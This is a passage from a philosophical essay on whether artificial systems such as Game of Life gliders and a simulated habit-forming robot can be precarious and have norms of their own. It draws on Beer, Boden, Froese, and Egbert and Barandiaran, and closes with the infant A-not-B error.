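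Whether a glider has died also depends on what counts as the same glider. Beer and colleagues say that a glider has ended if anything disrupts its organization, even for a single step. They admit that they could have counted a glider that re-forms at once as having survived, which would have moved the line between life and death. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, considers Beer's work one of the most complete attempts at a formal definition of an agent, but notes that it gives no general rule for which patterns are entities. Collisions are especially difficult, because if two gliders collide and one comes out, it may be unclear whether it is either of the original two. This doesn't matter in the worked example, because a beehive isn't a glider under any definition. But some glider deaths do depend partly on an observer's decision, and defenders of the metabolic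 view will say that a bacterium's death does not.

### Three kinds of fragility

The glider is also the example that Beer and Di Paolo used in 2023 to separate systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility.

*Systemic fragility* is a property of the whole system. According to Beer and colleagues, a system can be precarious in this sense only if its identity emerges from some underlying material into which it can decay. The glider meets this condition because it is a pattern in a grid of cells, and the cells remain in some other arrangement when the glider ends. A variable that a programmer has named "energy" doesn't meet it, because the variable isn't made of anything within the program that it could decay into.

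*Processual fragility* seems, from its name and from Di Paolo's earlier definition with Thompson, to belong to the processes that make up the whole, each of which would stop without support from the others. Di Paolo and Thompson considered the circular dependence among resting cells in an automaton trivial. In Life, that is fair for a region of dead cells, which stay dead without any live neighbours. But a live cell needs two or three live neighbours at every step to stay live, and for a glider on an empty grid, those neighbours can come only from the glider itself.

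At this level of description, the glider seems to be fragile in its processes as well, just as a bacterium is. When a bacterium breaks open, a particular reaction stops, even though the laws of chemistry still apply to the molecules that spill out. Similarly, the production of a particular live cell stops when the glider is gone, even though the rule still applies at every position. The rule's continued application therefore doesn't show that the glider's processes never stop.

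*Thermodynamic fragility* presumably concerns the need for energy shared by everything far from equilibrium. Beer and Di Paolo also use the glider to illustrate this kind of fragility, but something has to stand in for energy, because Conway's rule contains none. After we deleted (1,0), four live cells became six. The extra two used up nothing elsewhere in the grid, and cells release nothing when they die. Unlike a bacterium, which starves in pure water, a glider therefore can't run short of anything, and it lasts forever if left alone on an empty grid.

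The grid, the two states and the rule are what Beer and Di Paolo would call hardwired. Nothing that happens in the grid can damage them, so the glider doesn't have to maintain them, and only the pattern is fragile. At least in this case, then, software can be precarious in its whole patterns and the processes that make them up. It isn't precarious in its energy supply, unless the energy that runs the program somehow depends on what the pattern does. Conway also chose the rule that cells with too few live neighbours die, which raises the separate issue of decay that a programmer has written in.

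### Boden's three senses of metabolism

Margaret Boden approached the energy question by asking what people mean by "metabolism". Her target was strong artificial life, the idea that creatures existing only inside a computer could literally be alive. Christopher Langton, a founder of the field, had written that its ultimate goal was to create life in another medium, ideally a virtual one. *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (Boden 1999) distinguishes three senses of "metabolism", each more demanding than the one before. A longer version, from 1998, sets out the reasoning.

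In the weakest sense, metabolizing means depending on energy to exist. Virtual creatures metabolize in this sense, as their defenders point out, because unplugging the computers would destroy the creatures and their whole world. But this sense doesn't distinguish the glider from anything else in the machine. A simple Life program counts the neighbours of every cell at every step, so the computer does the same work for a glider, a beehive and an empty grid. All three depend on electricity that they do nothing to obtain.

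A stronger sense of metabolism requires each individual to have its own supply of energy and use it for its own activity. Boden's example is Elmer and Elsie, two mechanical tortoises that Grey Walter built around 1950. They metabolize in this sense because they moved around on battery power and stopped periodically to recharge. Simulated animals do not, even when the program gives each one an energy level that rises with eating and falls with fighting, because that level is only a number and the computer runs on electricity from the wall. A glider does not metabolize in this sense either, since it lacks even a simulated energy level.

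The strongest sense of metabolism is the biologist's, and it excludes the tortoises because somebody else built their bodies. Boden argues that a body that rebuilds itself needs a complicated chemistry. It has to make its own molecules, since it can't create matter from nothing. Energy isn't always available when the body needs it, so the body does better if it can store some. That requires some reactions to store energy, others to release it, and usually some way to remove waste. This sense also excludes virtual creatures and robots that aren't biochemical, though in 1998 Boden excluded only robots "as currently envisaged".

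That qualification was wise, because the argument gives good reasons to think a body that rebuilds itself must manage matter and energy, but much weaker reasons to think the matter must be biochemical. A robot that rebuilt itself from scrap metal would have the same problems of supply, storage and waste.

Boden's question was also about life, and a system could have norms without being alive. Her distinctions help us sort arguments about electricity. When someone says that a program is precarious because it needs power, or that it isn't precarious because its energy level is only a number, we can ask which of the three senses they mean. Premise 4 of the metabolic argument requires the strongest one.

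### Froese on death in software

Tom Froese, who worked on the simulated chemical patches mentioned earlier, argues that theories of life and mind as computation leave out precariousness. A computation is the same whatever carries it out. The logical operation OR gives the same result on a laptop, on paper or in someone's head, so smashing the laptop doesn't change what OR is. A theory that describes organisms only as computations therefore cannot include the fact that they can die. Froese follows Jonas in thinking that anything matters to organisms only because they can die.

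This is a persuasive criticism of such theories, but it doesn't yet exclude the glider, which can end while the laptop is intact. Froese grants that virtual agents can disintegrate, but he denies that they are precarious because their end is not irrevocable. After the glider has turned into a beehive, we can clear the grid and type in the original five cells, and the new glider will be exactly like the old one. For Froese there is only one glider, an abstract form that different machines realize at different times. A bacterium is a unique material individual, so it would still be dead even if someone built another just like it.

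Carlos Gershenson, whom Froese is answering, holds that the same is true of artificial systems. The particular instance is gone, even if it is easy to replace. Gershenson seems to have the stronger argument. "The glider" can mean a shape, which can't die, but it can also mean the pattern that occupied certain cells on a certain computer last Tuesday, which began and ended like any other event. Froese treats the running pattern as abstract and the living bacterium as concrete, which is close to assuming what he needs to show.

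Requiring irrevocability also fits badly with biology. Boden considers seeds and spores that have been frozen or entombed for centuries. Even if their metabolism had stopped completely, she says, we wouldn't call them dead as long as it could start again. An organism that can be stopped by freezing and later restarted still has a stake in finding food while it is active. Di Paolo and Thompson's definition of precariousness also doesn't depend on whether someone outside could restart a stopped process.

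Froese also argues that an individual must partly escape description by an observer, whereas a programmer can know everything about a virtual organism. Beer's exhaustive tests come close to giving us such knowledge of the glider, at least for one step ahead. But how much an observer knows about a system is a fact about the observer. If biologists someday had a complete model of *E. coli*, sugar would be no less useful to the bacteria in the dish. Froese replies that nobody could measure a living thing so completely without killing it. He may be right, but it is hard to see how a limit on measurement could give a bacterium its norms.

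### Whether a simulated process is a real one

Froese's contrast between real and virtual draws on the common idea that a simulation of something isn't the thing itself, which is sometimes true. Silverman and Bullock (2004) compare artificial light with artificial lime. Light from a bulb is real light, because physics puts sunlight, firelight and electric light in one category, but artificial lime is only an imitation of lime. Whether an artificial thing is real or an imitation depends on what it takes to belong to the category.

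A program that simulates *E. coli* breaks down no sugar, however accurate it is, because digestion happens to molecules. But a computer that sorts a list of names has really sorted it. Operational closure seems more like sorting, since its definition mentions only processes and which of them enable which. Mossio and his colleagues expressed closure in the lambda calculus. Estrada (2018) reports in *Conscious Enactive Computation* that they concluded there is no problem in principle with simulating it. If closure is only a matter of organization, a program with that organization would have closure itself.

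The glider has the further advantage of not being a simulation, since there is no biological original that it copies. Lenia, a smoother relative of the Game of Life, shows that the difference between simulating a pattern and producing one is real. The mathematics behind Lenia describes continuous change, which a computer approximates in small steps. Davis and Bongard reported in 2022 that some Lenia patterns fall apart when the steps are too fine, even though finer steps should approximate the mathematics better. These patterns evidently belong to the computation that runs them and aren't copies of patterns in the continuous mathematics, because they couldn't last there.

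So the glider really is a pattern that keeps itself going by its own organization, and it really ends. Calling it virtual doesn't settle whether it also has something at stake. That depends on whether having something at stake is like sorting, which software can actually do, or like digestion, which software can only simulate. The habit view and the metabolic view disagree about this.

### The rule, the hardware and the laws of chemistry

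A defender of the metabolic view can accept all of this and still object that the glider contributes very little to its own persistence. It didn't make Conway's rule or the computer, and it maintains neither. The obvious reply is that a bacterium didn't make the laws of chemistry either. But the rule and the computer are different cases, and the reply works much better for the rule.

Conway's rule holds everywhere in the grid, whether or not there is a glider, and nothing in the grid can break it. In these respects it resembles a law of nature, and Beer and colleagues call it a kind of physics. If a bacterium can have norms without making the laws of nature, a glider can't be disqualified from having them just because it doesn't make Conway's rule.

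But bacteria also make things that direct chemistry locally, such as enzymes and membranes. These are constraints in Moreno and Mossio's sense, and the glider has nothing that clearly corresponds to them. An enzyme lasts through many reactions and steers each one. In the glider, every cell's state influences its neighbours in the same step that may change it. Estrada makes a similar complaint about Villalobos and Dewhurst's Turing machine. Its closed loop has only one level, between the machine and its tape, whereas Mossio's account of organisms seems to require at least two.

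Estrada tries to repair the proposal by pointing to closed paths, which are sequences of states that lead back to where they began. The machine's program very often contains such paths, and the glider completes one every four steps if we ignore its change of position. But Estrada's own example is water that someone freezes and then thaws. The water returns to its earlier state without doing anything to get there, so returning to a state can't be enough for self-maintenance.

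The comparison to chemistry fails for the hardware because computers need upkeep, unlike laws of nature. The main memory of an ordinary computer stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away within a fraction of a second or so, and a circuit has to keep rewriting it. So the physical states that carry the glider do tend to fall apart, but the memory circuit does the work of preventing this, and does it for the dead cells as well. *Modelling the Threat from AI* objects more generally that comparisons between organisms and computers don't explain how information keeps a living system physically intact. Information doesn't have to do this in a computer, because the power supply and the people who maintain the machine keep it running.

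Depending on outside help doesn't in itself rule out having norms of one's own, since *E. coli* depends on a gut that its host keeps warm and supplied with food. But the bacterium still has to take in sugar and turn it into membrane, and if it stops, it will die even in a warm gut. The glider has no comparable task. Its live cells determine where the next live cells will be, but they have no effect on whether the computer will have power for the next step. In a program that skips the empty regions of the grid, a glider does affect power use, but only by increasing it.

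Once we count energy costs, the objection becomes that nothing the glider does helps to secure the energy its continuation uses, and no longer depends on who made the rule or who owns the computer. This is a serious objection for anyone who thinks, as Jonas did, that a stake requires need. It has less force against someone who thinks a fragile organization is enough, but that person also has to accept that the beehive has a stake.

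The objection doesn't apply to all software. In Tierra, a virtual world built by the ecologist Tom Ray, strings of code copy themselves and compete for computer memory. Boden describes how some strings lost their own copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. These strings were shorter, so more of them fitted into the same space. They don't produce energy or repair the memory chips, and they don't metabolize in Boden's strongest sense. But unlike a glider's behaviour, theirs affects how much of a limited resource they get.

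## A simulated robot that forms habits

Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, built a simulated robot that forms habits. Each performance of a habit makes the next more likely, and the habit fades if nobody performs it. A glider alone on an empty grid, by contrast, lasts forever, and repeating its cycle doesn't make it more secure. A habit is more like a path across a lawn. Walkers wear down the grass, the bare line attracts more walkers, and the grass grows back if they stop coming. The robot's behaviour wears similar paths through a space of sensor readings and motor speeds.

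Psychologists once gave habit a much larger role than they do now. William James called animals bundles of habits, but the behaviourists later reduced a habit to the probability that a stimulus triggers a response. Egbert and Barandiaran want to restore the richer notion. They define a habit as a pattern of coordination between sensing and moving. The mechanism that generates the pattern keeps it stable, and performing the pattern keeps the mechanism stable in turn. They add that repetition has to strengthen the pattern. This definition doesn't require a body that rebuilds itself, so the robot, which has habits in this sense but no metabolism, is probably the simplest working example of the habit view.

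### Sensorimotor space and its nodes

If a robot has one light sensor and one motor, we can plot its sensor reading and motor speed at any moment as a point on a plane. This plane is the robot's *sensorimotor space*. A robot with two sensors and two motors needs four dimensions, and an animal with three chemical sensors and five muscles would need eight. Egbert and Barandiaran rescale every reading and speed to run from 0 to 1.

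As the robot behaves, its point traces a line. If the robot drives back and forth in front of a lamp, the line is a closed loop, because the sensor reading and motor speed keep returning together to earlier values. The controller directly changes only the motor speed. The sensor reading depends on the lamp and on where the robot has gone, so the surroundings also affect the loop's shape.

Egbert and Barandiaran call their controller an *iterant deformable sensorimotor medium*. It is deformable because the robot's movements change it, and iterant because these changes make similar movements more likely in future. It consists of *nodes*, which the program adds as the robot moves. Each node records where in sensorimotor space the robot was and how its sensor readings and motor speeds were changing at that moment. It also has a weight, which starts at 0 and later rises or falls. The program adds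 a node only where existing ones are sparse or their weights have fallen low.

Ten time units after its creation, a node starts to steer the robot. Without the delay, the newest nodes would outweigh the older ones, and the robot would mostly continue whatever it had just been doing. A node affects the motors in two ways. It changes their speed in the same way the speed was changing when the program made the node, and it pulls the robot's state toward the node's position. The pull acts only at right angles to the recorded direction of travel, so it brings the state back to the path without slowing its movement along the path.

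The motors follow an average over all the nodes, in which near nodes count for much more than distant ones and heavy nodes for more than light ones. Suppose the robot's state is equally close to two nodes. At the first, which has an influence of 1, the motor speed was rising by 0.1 per time unit. At the second, which has an influence of 0.5, it was falling by 0.1. If we ignore the sideways pull, the motor speed now rises by (1 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1) / 1.5, or about 0.033 per time unit, a third of the rate at the first node.

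### How a node fades and recovers

The weight w of each node changes according to one equation:

dw/dt = −1 + 10d, where d = 2/(1 + exp(1000r²))

Here r is the distance in sensorimotor space from the robot's current state to the node. When the robot is at the node, r is 0 and d is 1, so the node gains 9 in weight per time unit. When the robot is far away, d is close to 0 and the node loses about 1 per time unit. A node therefore keeps the same weight if the robot spends a tenth of the time at it and the rest far away, since 9 × 0.1 equals 1 × 0.9. The node gains weight whenever the robot is within about 0.054 of it, roughly a twentieth of the range of one sensor. At that distance d is 0.1, and gain and loss balance.

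A second equation converts weight into influence:

influence = 2/(1 + exp(−0.0025w))

A new node has a weight of 0 and an influence of 1. Without a visit, its influence falls to about 0.45 after 500 time units, about 0.15 after 1,000, and little more than 0.01 after 2,000. The robot can reverse 1,000 time units of decay by staying at the node for about 111. The influence never exceeds 2, however often the robot returns.

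A tenth of the time is quite a demanding condition for a robot that keeps moving. If the robot circles a loop at a steady speed, passing each node once per circuit, the first equation implies that the nodes keep their weight only if the loop is shorter than about 0.68. On a longer loop, every node slowly fades. But once the nodes in some stretch have faded enough, the program adds new ones there, which record the same movement because the robot is still making it. A pattern can therefore apparently outlast all the nodes that first produced it, much as a bacterium outlasts its molecules.

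The averaging also poses a difficulty for the habit view, because a node's effect depends on its influence relative to its neighbours. If both nodes in the example above lose half their influence, the motor speed still rises by 0.033. So in this model a pattern ends when newer or better-used nodes in the same region outweigh its own, not just because its nodes fade. Egbert and Barandiaran say that without re-enactment all the nodes degrade and every pattern eventually ceases to exist. Their equations do imply that the nodes degrade, but the claim that every pattern ceases to exist seems a little too strong.

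### Three experiments

The first experiment used the robot with one sensor and one motor, starting at −2.5 on a line with a lamp at position 0. For 20 time units a training program drove it back and forth on one side of the lamp while the medium recorded nodes. Then the medium took over control, and the robot went on oscillating at about the same distance from the lamp, with about the same speed and width. At time 35 Egbert and Barandiaran put the robot back at its starting point, which gave it a combination of light and motor speed it hadn't encountered before. It soon returned to the same oscillation.

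This shows that the medium can store a movement and recover it after a disturbance. The experiment was too short to show whether the movement sustains itself, since even a node that the robot never revisited would have lost less than 5 percent of its influence by time 35. The medium also can't reproduce every movement. For example, the robot couldn't learn to oscillate widely for ten seconds and then narrowly for ten seconds, because the medium has no clock and neither the sensor reading nor the motor speed indicates when to switch.

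In the second experiment the robot had two wheels and two directional light sensors and moved on a square surface with a lamp in the middle. A robot that left the square on one side reappeared on the opposite side. Three training programs each controlled a robot for 100 time units. The first drove each wheel toward a speed of 1 minus 1.5 times the reading of the sensor on the same side. A lamp on the left slowed the left wheel, so the robot turned toward the lamp, and it slowed to a stop as it got close. The second did the same but added a side-to-side wiggle. The third crossed the connections, so a lamp on the left slowed the right wheel and the robot turned away. Every 50 time units Egbert and Barandiaran moved the robot to a random place and gave its motors random speeds.

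After the medium took over, the first two robots kept approaching the lamp and the third kept avoiding it. The robot that had wiggled during training kept wiggling. In the long run, the behaviour showed no sign of changing, even though the run lasted longer than nodes would have stayed effective without reinforcement. Egbert and Barandiaran call this their first clear example of a habit. They attribute it to the nodes steering the robot back to the states where those nodes lie, which restores the nodes' weight.

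That explanation fits the equations well. But persistence alone is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because nodes that all faded together would keep steering the robot in the same way until something outweighed them. A run with the reinforcement term switched off would have tested the explanation directly.

The third experiment had no training. Egbert and Barandiaran filled the medium with 5,000 nodes by taking 100 random walks through the four-dimensional space. They then repeatedly released the robot from random positions, ran it for 100 time units each time, and observed its behaviour in the last 25. They sorted its tracks by eye into five groups. In one, the robot drove round the lamp in a square with rounded corners. All of this robot's habits kept it fairly near the lamp, but robots with other random nodes had habits that kept them away, and some had habits of both kinds.

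Some of the patterns were temporary. One robot turned in tight circles that each brought it slightly closer to the lamp. The circling strengthened the nodes that produced it, but it also moved the robot into a region where a different set of nodes took over and the circling stopped.

This experiment matters most for the question of norms, because nobody chose any of these patterns. The random nodes stood in for whatever starts habits in animals, such as reflexes or help from parents. But an observer sorted the patterns by eye, and so partly decided how many habits there were. The same difficulty came up with colliding gliders, which have exact shapes. It is worse here because nobody has said how much a habit can change before it counts as a different one.

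### How sight and hearing limit which habits form

A later study with a similar controller, *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022), examined how a robot's body and surroundings affect the habits it can form. It compared robots that differed only in their sensors. The sensors on "visual" robots responded most when they were close to a moving source and facing it. Those on "auditory" robots responded to how fast they were approaching the source or moving away from it, much as a siren sounds higher when it approaches.

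The 2022 version of the medium also changed what happens to neglected nodes. A node has full influence while its weight is above zero and none at zero. This removes the problem with averaging, because nodes that have all faded together no longer steer the robot. Where few active nodes are nearby, the motors change at random. If something prevents the robot from performing a habit for long enough, the habit's nodes are gone, and the robot moves at random in that region until a new pattern becomes established. This makes the 2022 version the better example of software-level precariousness.

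A robot's habits could survive a long interruption if it returned to them in time. One visual robot formed a habit around time 250, stopped performing it, and took it up again around time 1,250. A few performances then strengthened the nodes enough for them to last until near the end of the run. The study describes this robot and one auditory robot in detail because they showed a wide variety of habits and went back to earlier ones. These two aren't typical, since some of the other robots quickly settled into a single pattern and stayed there.

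One visual robot and one auditory robot each formed a habit of circling the source at about the same distance. The behaviour might look the same from above, but the two robots passed through quite different sequences of sensor readings and speeds. A visual robot's two sensors face different ways, so the single source can't strongly stimulate both at once. An auditory robot's readings don't weaken with distance, and they tended to move away from a central value in short arcs and then return to it.

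The study also compared the motor speeds of 50 visual and 50 auditory robots. Robots with the same kind of sensor had motor speeds more like one another's than like those of the other group. Without habits, both groups would have moved at random, with the same distribution of motor speeds. The published test results look odd, because the larger of the two t values has the larger p value, but the plotted distributions visibly differ. Changing the sensors evidently changed which movements could keep recurring.

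A habit therefore isn't stored in the controller. If the robot had different sensors, or the room had no lamp, the readings would differ, so the same nodes would produce different movements and might never get the visits they need. Egbert and Barandiaran had already warned in 2014 against confusing a habit with its nodes. The habit also includes the repeated movement and the features of the body and the room that bring the robot back to where it was. The question of what would perish then has a fairly good answer. It is the cycle that runs through the nodes, motors, surroundings and sensors, which can end while the program and the computer continue to work.

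A habit is threatened when the program keeps running but something stops the robot from behaving as it used to. We could cause this by moving the lamp, disabling a wheel, or holding the robot in a corner for a few thousand time units. Pausing the program doesn't threaten a habit, because the weights stop changing when the robot stops moving, and everything resumes where it left off.

### What the habit succeeds at

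If the habit has a norm, that norm can't be about light, because the light-avoiding robot in the second experiment kept its habit going just as well as the light-seeking ones did. Light doesn't charge a battery or repair anything in the model, so neither kind of robot is better off. The experimenters could say that the first robot succeeded at finding the lamp, but this would be an assigned norm, and nothing in the program referred to that norm after time 100.

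A habit succeeds if it recurs often enough to keep itself possible, and fails otherwise. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* acknowledges that the only norm in the model is the persistence of the behaviour and of the mechanism that produces it. It contrasts the habit with a self-driving car that takes someone to dinner. The car solves a problem for its hungry passenger, while the habit's problem is its own, because it disappears unless it is performed again.

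This standard is very thin, but it differs from any that metabolism supplies. Smoking is one of the study's examples of self-reinforcing behaviour. By the standard of recurrence, a smoking habit succeeds each time the smoker lights a cigarette and fails if the smoker quits, even though quitting is better for the smoker's lungs. If habits do have norms, those norms can conflict with the norms of the body that performs the habits, and would be hard to derive from them. Egbert and Barandiaran likewise say that a habit can benefit or harm its host. Their robot can't illustrate the conflict because it has no needs that a habit could interfere with. They propose adding a variable like blood sugar to study how unhealthy habits form.

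The norm also seems to belong to the habit and not to the robot. When the circling robot drifted into another region, one pattern of behavior ended and another began. The robot carried on, and it is hard to see how things had gone badly for it. This is awkward for the question of whether an artificial agent can have something at stake, because the simulation seems to contain many habits that each have a stake but no agent that has one. Egbert and Barandiaran leave open whether a single habit is enough for autonomy or whether that takes a network of habits that regulate one another.

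The robot also lacks the adaptivity that Thompson requires. A cell with adaptivity responds to its worsening prospects, but nothing in either version of the robot makes it return to a habit because the habit is fading. The sideways pull helps preserve a habit by bringing a displaced robot back toward familiar states, but it depends on where the nodes are and how strong they are compared with others nearby. In the 2014 model, a habit that is about to lose out to its neighbours pulls on the robot less than a secure one does, so the help weakens as the danger grows. In the 2022 model, a node pulls as hard just before its weight reaches zero as it did when it was created, and then stops.

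The 2014 paper says that habits might differ in how well they adjust to changed conditions, but leaves the question to later work. For now the robot's habits are robust, meaning they survive some disturbances, but they don't look adaptive in Di Paolo's sense. On Thompson's account they would therefore have no norms. The 2009 account doesn't require adaptivity, and on that account there is a reasonable case that the 2022 robot's habits do have norms.

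### Whether the programmer wrote the norm

The weights fall because Egbert and Barandiaran put −1 in an equation. If they had put 0, no node would have faded, and the program would still have run. A critic can therefore say that the habit is like the file that a program deletes after ten idle minutes, and that any standard it meets is an assigned norm.

Five years before the habit model, Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, made a similar objection to the robots of their time. They discussed a hypothetical robot, described by Bourgine and Stewart, that must keep moving around a table without falling off. Bourgine and Stewart counted the robot as cognitive as long as it met these conditions. Froese and Ziemke asked what would happen if the experimenter also required it to stay on the left half of the table. By the same reasoning, the robot would stop being cognitive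 when it crossed the middle, even though crossing makes a difference only to the experimenter and not to the robot.

Their second case is closer to the habit model. Di Paolo had simulated a robot with an artificial neural network. Whenever a neuron fired too much or too little, its incoming connections changed until its firing returned to the permitted range. An evolutionary procedure selected robots that could approach lights and keep their neurons in range. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right light sensors, which made the robots turn away from the lights. This pushed the neurons out of range, and their connections began to change. Some robots eventually approached lights again, although none had experienced this swap during evolution.

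Froese and Ziemke admired this work but denied that it gave the robot norms of its own, because the limits on the neurons were still "externally imposed". They also noted that the link between the neurons' stability and the robot's success was largely arbitrary. A network might evolve in which the neurons returned to their range while the robot kept driving away from the light. A neuron also continues to exist when it is outside its range, and the robot, like the torpedo that Jonas discussed, is the same system whether it is running or switched off.

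The habit model escapes part of this objection. When the robot on the table crosses the middle, it breaks the rule and nothing else happens. In the 2022 model, a habit's nodes produce the behaviour, so the behaviour stops when they fade, and no observer has to record the failure. The link between the nodes and the behaviour also isn't arbitrary in the way that Froese and Ziemke criticized, because the nodes stay in good order only if the habit keeps occurring.

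That doesn't yet answer the comparison with the deleted file. Suppose a programmer writes a small program that sets a timer to zero every minute and deletes itself if the timer reaches ten. The program keeps existing only because of what it does, and when it ends it is really gone. Few people would say it has a norm of its own, because the programmer decided what it had to do and what would happen if it didn't.

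I think the best reply in the habit's defence is that Egbert and Barandiaran wrote a rule about fading, not the habit itself. The equation applies to every node alike, has no terms for lamps or circles, and favours no pattern over another. Whether a rounded square around the lamp can keep itself going depends on the robot's wheels and sensors, the position of the lamp, the other nodes, and what the robot has done before. Egbert and Barandiaran had to run the program to find out which habits would form. In the self-deleting program, by contrast, anyone can read the condition of failure in the code, and it applies to one activity that the programmer picked.

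The glider supports the same distinction, since its conditions of survival are intrinsic in Beer's sense even though Conway wrote the rule. A habit's conditions seem intrinsic in the same way. Bacteria didn't set the rate at which proteins break down either.

Froese and Ziemke themselves offer some support for this reply. They recommend that designers set up conditions in which an agent can form itself, instead of engineering one directly. The third experiment, with its random nodes and no task, comes fairly close to this. They also discuss EcoBot-II, a robot powered by microbes that digest organic matter. If such a robot could keep itself powered by gathering food for the microbes, the foraging and the microbes would depend on each other. Froese and Ziemke say the robot still wouldn't be autonomous, but the pattern of activity that joined it to its surroundings might be. This is very nearly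 the habit view, and they thought a similar change of perspective might reveal autonomous patterns in other robots that aren't autonomous themselves.

They were cautious, though. They said that nobody yet knew how to identify an autonomous system among abstract patterns of behaviour, where there is no membrane to look for, and they asked what counts as a process once we leave out energy. The habit model makes the first problem easier, since one can follow which nodes the robot keeps revisiting. It doesn't solve the second, because, as Egbert and Barandiaran say, the model has no thermodynamics. They compare habits to the rolling currents in a pan of heated liquid, which disappear when the heat goes off, but the only thing in the model that corresponds to the heat is the continued running of the program.

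The critic still has a point, because the robot's habit has to make up for a loss that was deliberately programmed in. A cell falls apart by itself, and keeping it together takes work. In the robot's program, a number stays the same unless an instruction changes it, so the computer has to do extra work at every step to make the weights fall. A defender of the habit view can say that what matters is whether the pattern would cease without its own activity, whatever makes it tend to cease. I find this persuasive about precariousness, but it won't satisfy anyone who agrees with Jonas that a stake requires need.

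The model also can't show that precarious patterns tend to arise in software when nobody is trying to produce them. The researchers included fading because they wanted habits that had to sustain themselves, and according to the 2022 study, the medium was designed to capture the enactive idea of autonomy. The model does show that such patterns are possible, and that a general rule about fading can produce particular conditions of failure that no programmer specified. The programmer still fixes how often any pattern has to recur. Changing the 10 in the equation to 5, for example, would require the robot to be at a node a fifth of the time instead of a tenth.

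The 2022 study also concedes that the robot's body is not at stake, a point defenders of the metabolic view will welcome. Even if someone built the robot with real wheels and sensors, a habit could die out without damaging its body. According to the study, what is at stake is the mapping from sensor readings to movements, which exists only while the robot keeps using it.

### Rivers and trails

A river also carves a channel that guides the water, and a channel with no water in it slowly fills up. Egbert and Barandiaran explain how their medium works by comparing it to a river's drainage basin and to trails through grass. These comparisons are helpful, but they also raise a problem for anyone who says that a self-sustaining pattern has a norm simply because it could fail to recur. An unused footpath will grow over, and it would be strange to say that the path had failed at something, except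 perhaps from the point of view of the people who wanted to use it. *Living systems* raises a more general form of this worry, arguing that two-way dynamics between a system and its environment don't justify talk of purposes even in organisms.

One difference is that a habit produces the movements that renew it, while the people who wear a path into a lawn have their own reasons for crossing and would cross it somewhere even if the path were gone. But the river example weakens this answer, because the channel directs the water that deepens it, and the water has no reasons. The robot's motors would also keep turning without any particular habit, just as the water would keep running downhill without that particular channel.

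A single habit in this model therefore has its own conditions of failure, at least in the sense that nobody assigned them, but so does a river channel. To explain why a habit can do badly and a channel can't, the habit view needs something that a single habit lacks. One candidate is adaptivity. Another is the dependence of habits on one another, which the robot already shows in a simple form. A habit of avoiding the lamp keeps the robot out of the states in which light-seeking habits could develop, so the survival of one habit can depend on the absence of others.

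## An infant who searches in the wrong place

An adult shows a ten-month-old girl a toy, hides it in a box at location A and lets her look for it. She finds it, and they repeat this at least twice. Then the adult hides the toy in another box, at location B, while the girl watches. After a few seconds the adult lets her search, and she searches at A again. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget made this mistake famous, and psychologists call it the A-not-B error. Infants typically make it between eight and twelve months of age.

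Barandiaran and Rama use the error to develop the idea that habits have norms because they depend on one another. The simulated robot showed only a very simple form of this dependence. To find a toy, an infant has to hold herself up, look, remember, reach and grasp, and these actions have to fit together. Her mistake is also a good test for the metabolic view, because nothing in her metabolism seems to make B the right place to look.

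The error becomes more likely the more often the infant has found the toy at A. It also requires a delay between hiding and searching, about three seconds at eight months and five seconds at ten months, but disappears if the delay is very long. Infants who only have to look toward the toy don't reliably make the error. Infants who sat for the A trials do better if they stand for the B trials. In 1978 J. G. Bremner moved infants to the other side of the table after the A trials. They went left again, as they had learned to do, which now took them to the toy at B.

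These results suggest that the infant is partly repeating a movement. Piaget had attributed the error to infants' incomplete understanding of objects. Esther Thelen and Linda Smith later argued that it comes from the same processes that produce a successful reach. Each search at A strengthens a motor memory of reaching there. Seeing the toy disappear at B leaves a short-term memory, but this weakens during the delay, so the motor memory prevails and the infant reaches to A. Barandiaran and Rama adopt this explanation, which also makes similar errors in cats, dogs, horses, donkeys and mules less surprising.

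### Whose mistake it is

The infant's behaviour after the search suggests that she is failing by a norm of her own, and not only by the experimenter's decision that B is correct. Infants look at the people around them more often just after searching in the wrong place. Some become frustrated and give up. Barandiaran and Rama also report, from conversations with experimental psychologists, that some infants go straight from the empty box at A to the box at B. If the infant were only carrying out a habit of going to A, finding the box empty would make no difference to her, since she has gone to A either way.

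The bacterium that swims toward methyl-aspartate makes an error because it gets nothing to eat. The infant's error is different, because there is no food in either box and searching at A takes about as much energy as searching at B. A defender of the metabolic view could reply that infants play because playing teaches them skills they will need to survive. That may well explain why infants want toys, but it doesn't explain why going to A is a mistake on this trial, because the infant could get useful practice from either search.

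The mistake may even be good for her. According to Melissa Clearfield and colleagues (2006), infants need a period of repeating themselves in this way before they can behave flexibly. If so, searching at A serves her long-term needs, but she still fails to find the toy. The standard by which she fails must therefore come from something other than those needs.

### Why a goal can't just be where behaviour ends up

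Barandiaran and Rama think the standard comes from the infant's goal. On one common view, a goal is an *attractor*, a state toward which a system tends from many starting points, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. If a goal is an attractor, we can explain behaviour by its goal without supposing that the future causes the present.

If a system's goal is whatever state it ends up in, it can never fail to reach its goal. The infant's goal must have been A because her hand ended up there, and every animal's goal must be death because every animal dies. Goals also stop attracting us once we reach them, whereas the ball stays at the bottom of the bowl.

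Barandiaran and Rama therefore describe a goal as a temporary attractor that belongs to a larger organization of goals. They compare behaviour to a ball rolling on an elastic sheet that changes shape as the ball moves. The agent is the whole process that shapes the sheet, not the ball. When the agent reaches a goal, the sheet changes and the ball rolls somewhere else.

The larger organization is easier to see in their example of a party guest who wants ginger ale in his favourite glass. He needs both, but there are several ways to get each. If the fridge has no ginger ale, he can try the pantry, then a shop, then a café. If none of them has any, he can ask himself why he wanted it. Perhaps he wanted to feel at ease among his friends, and iced tea would do. Barandiaran and Rama call this organization a *heterarchy*, because real goals overlap and conflict too much to form a neat hierarchy.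 The most general goal is to maintain the whole organization of the agent's behaviour, which is different from keeping the body alive.

### Three requirements for goal-directed behaviour

The first requirement is *initiation*, which means that at some point the goal has to begin shaping what the agent does. When a woman comes across a fifty-euro note on the pavement and bends down to pick it up, the bending is directed at the note, but the walk that led her to it was not.

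Once the behaviour has started, the agent must be able to adjust it to suit the goal. This is *modulatory execution*. It includes small corrections, such as keeping one's balance on loose stones, and larger changes, such as taking another street when the usual one is closed.

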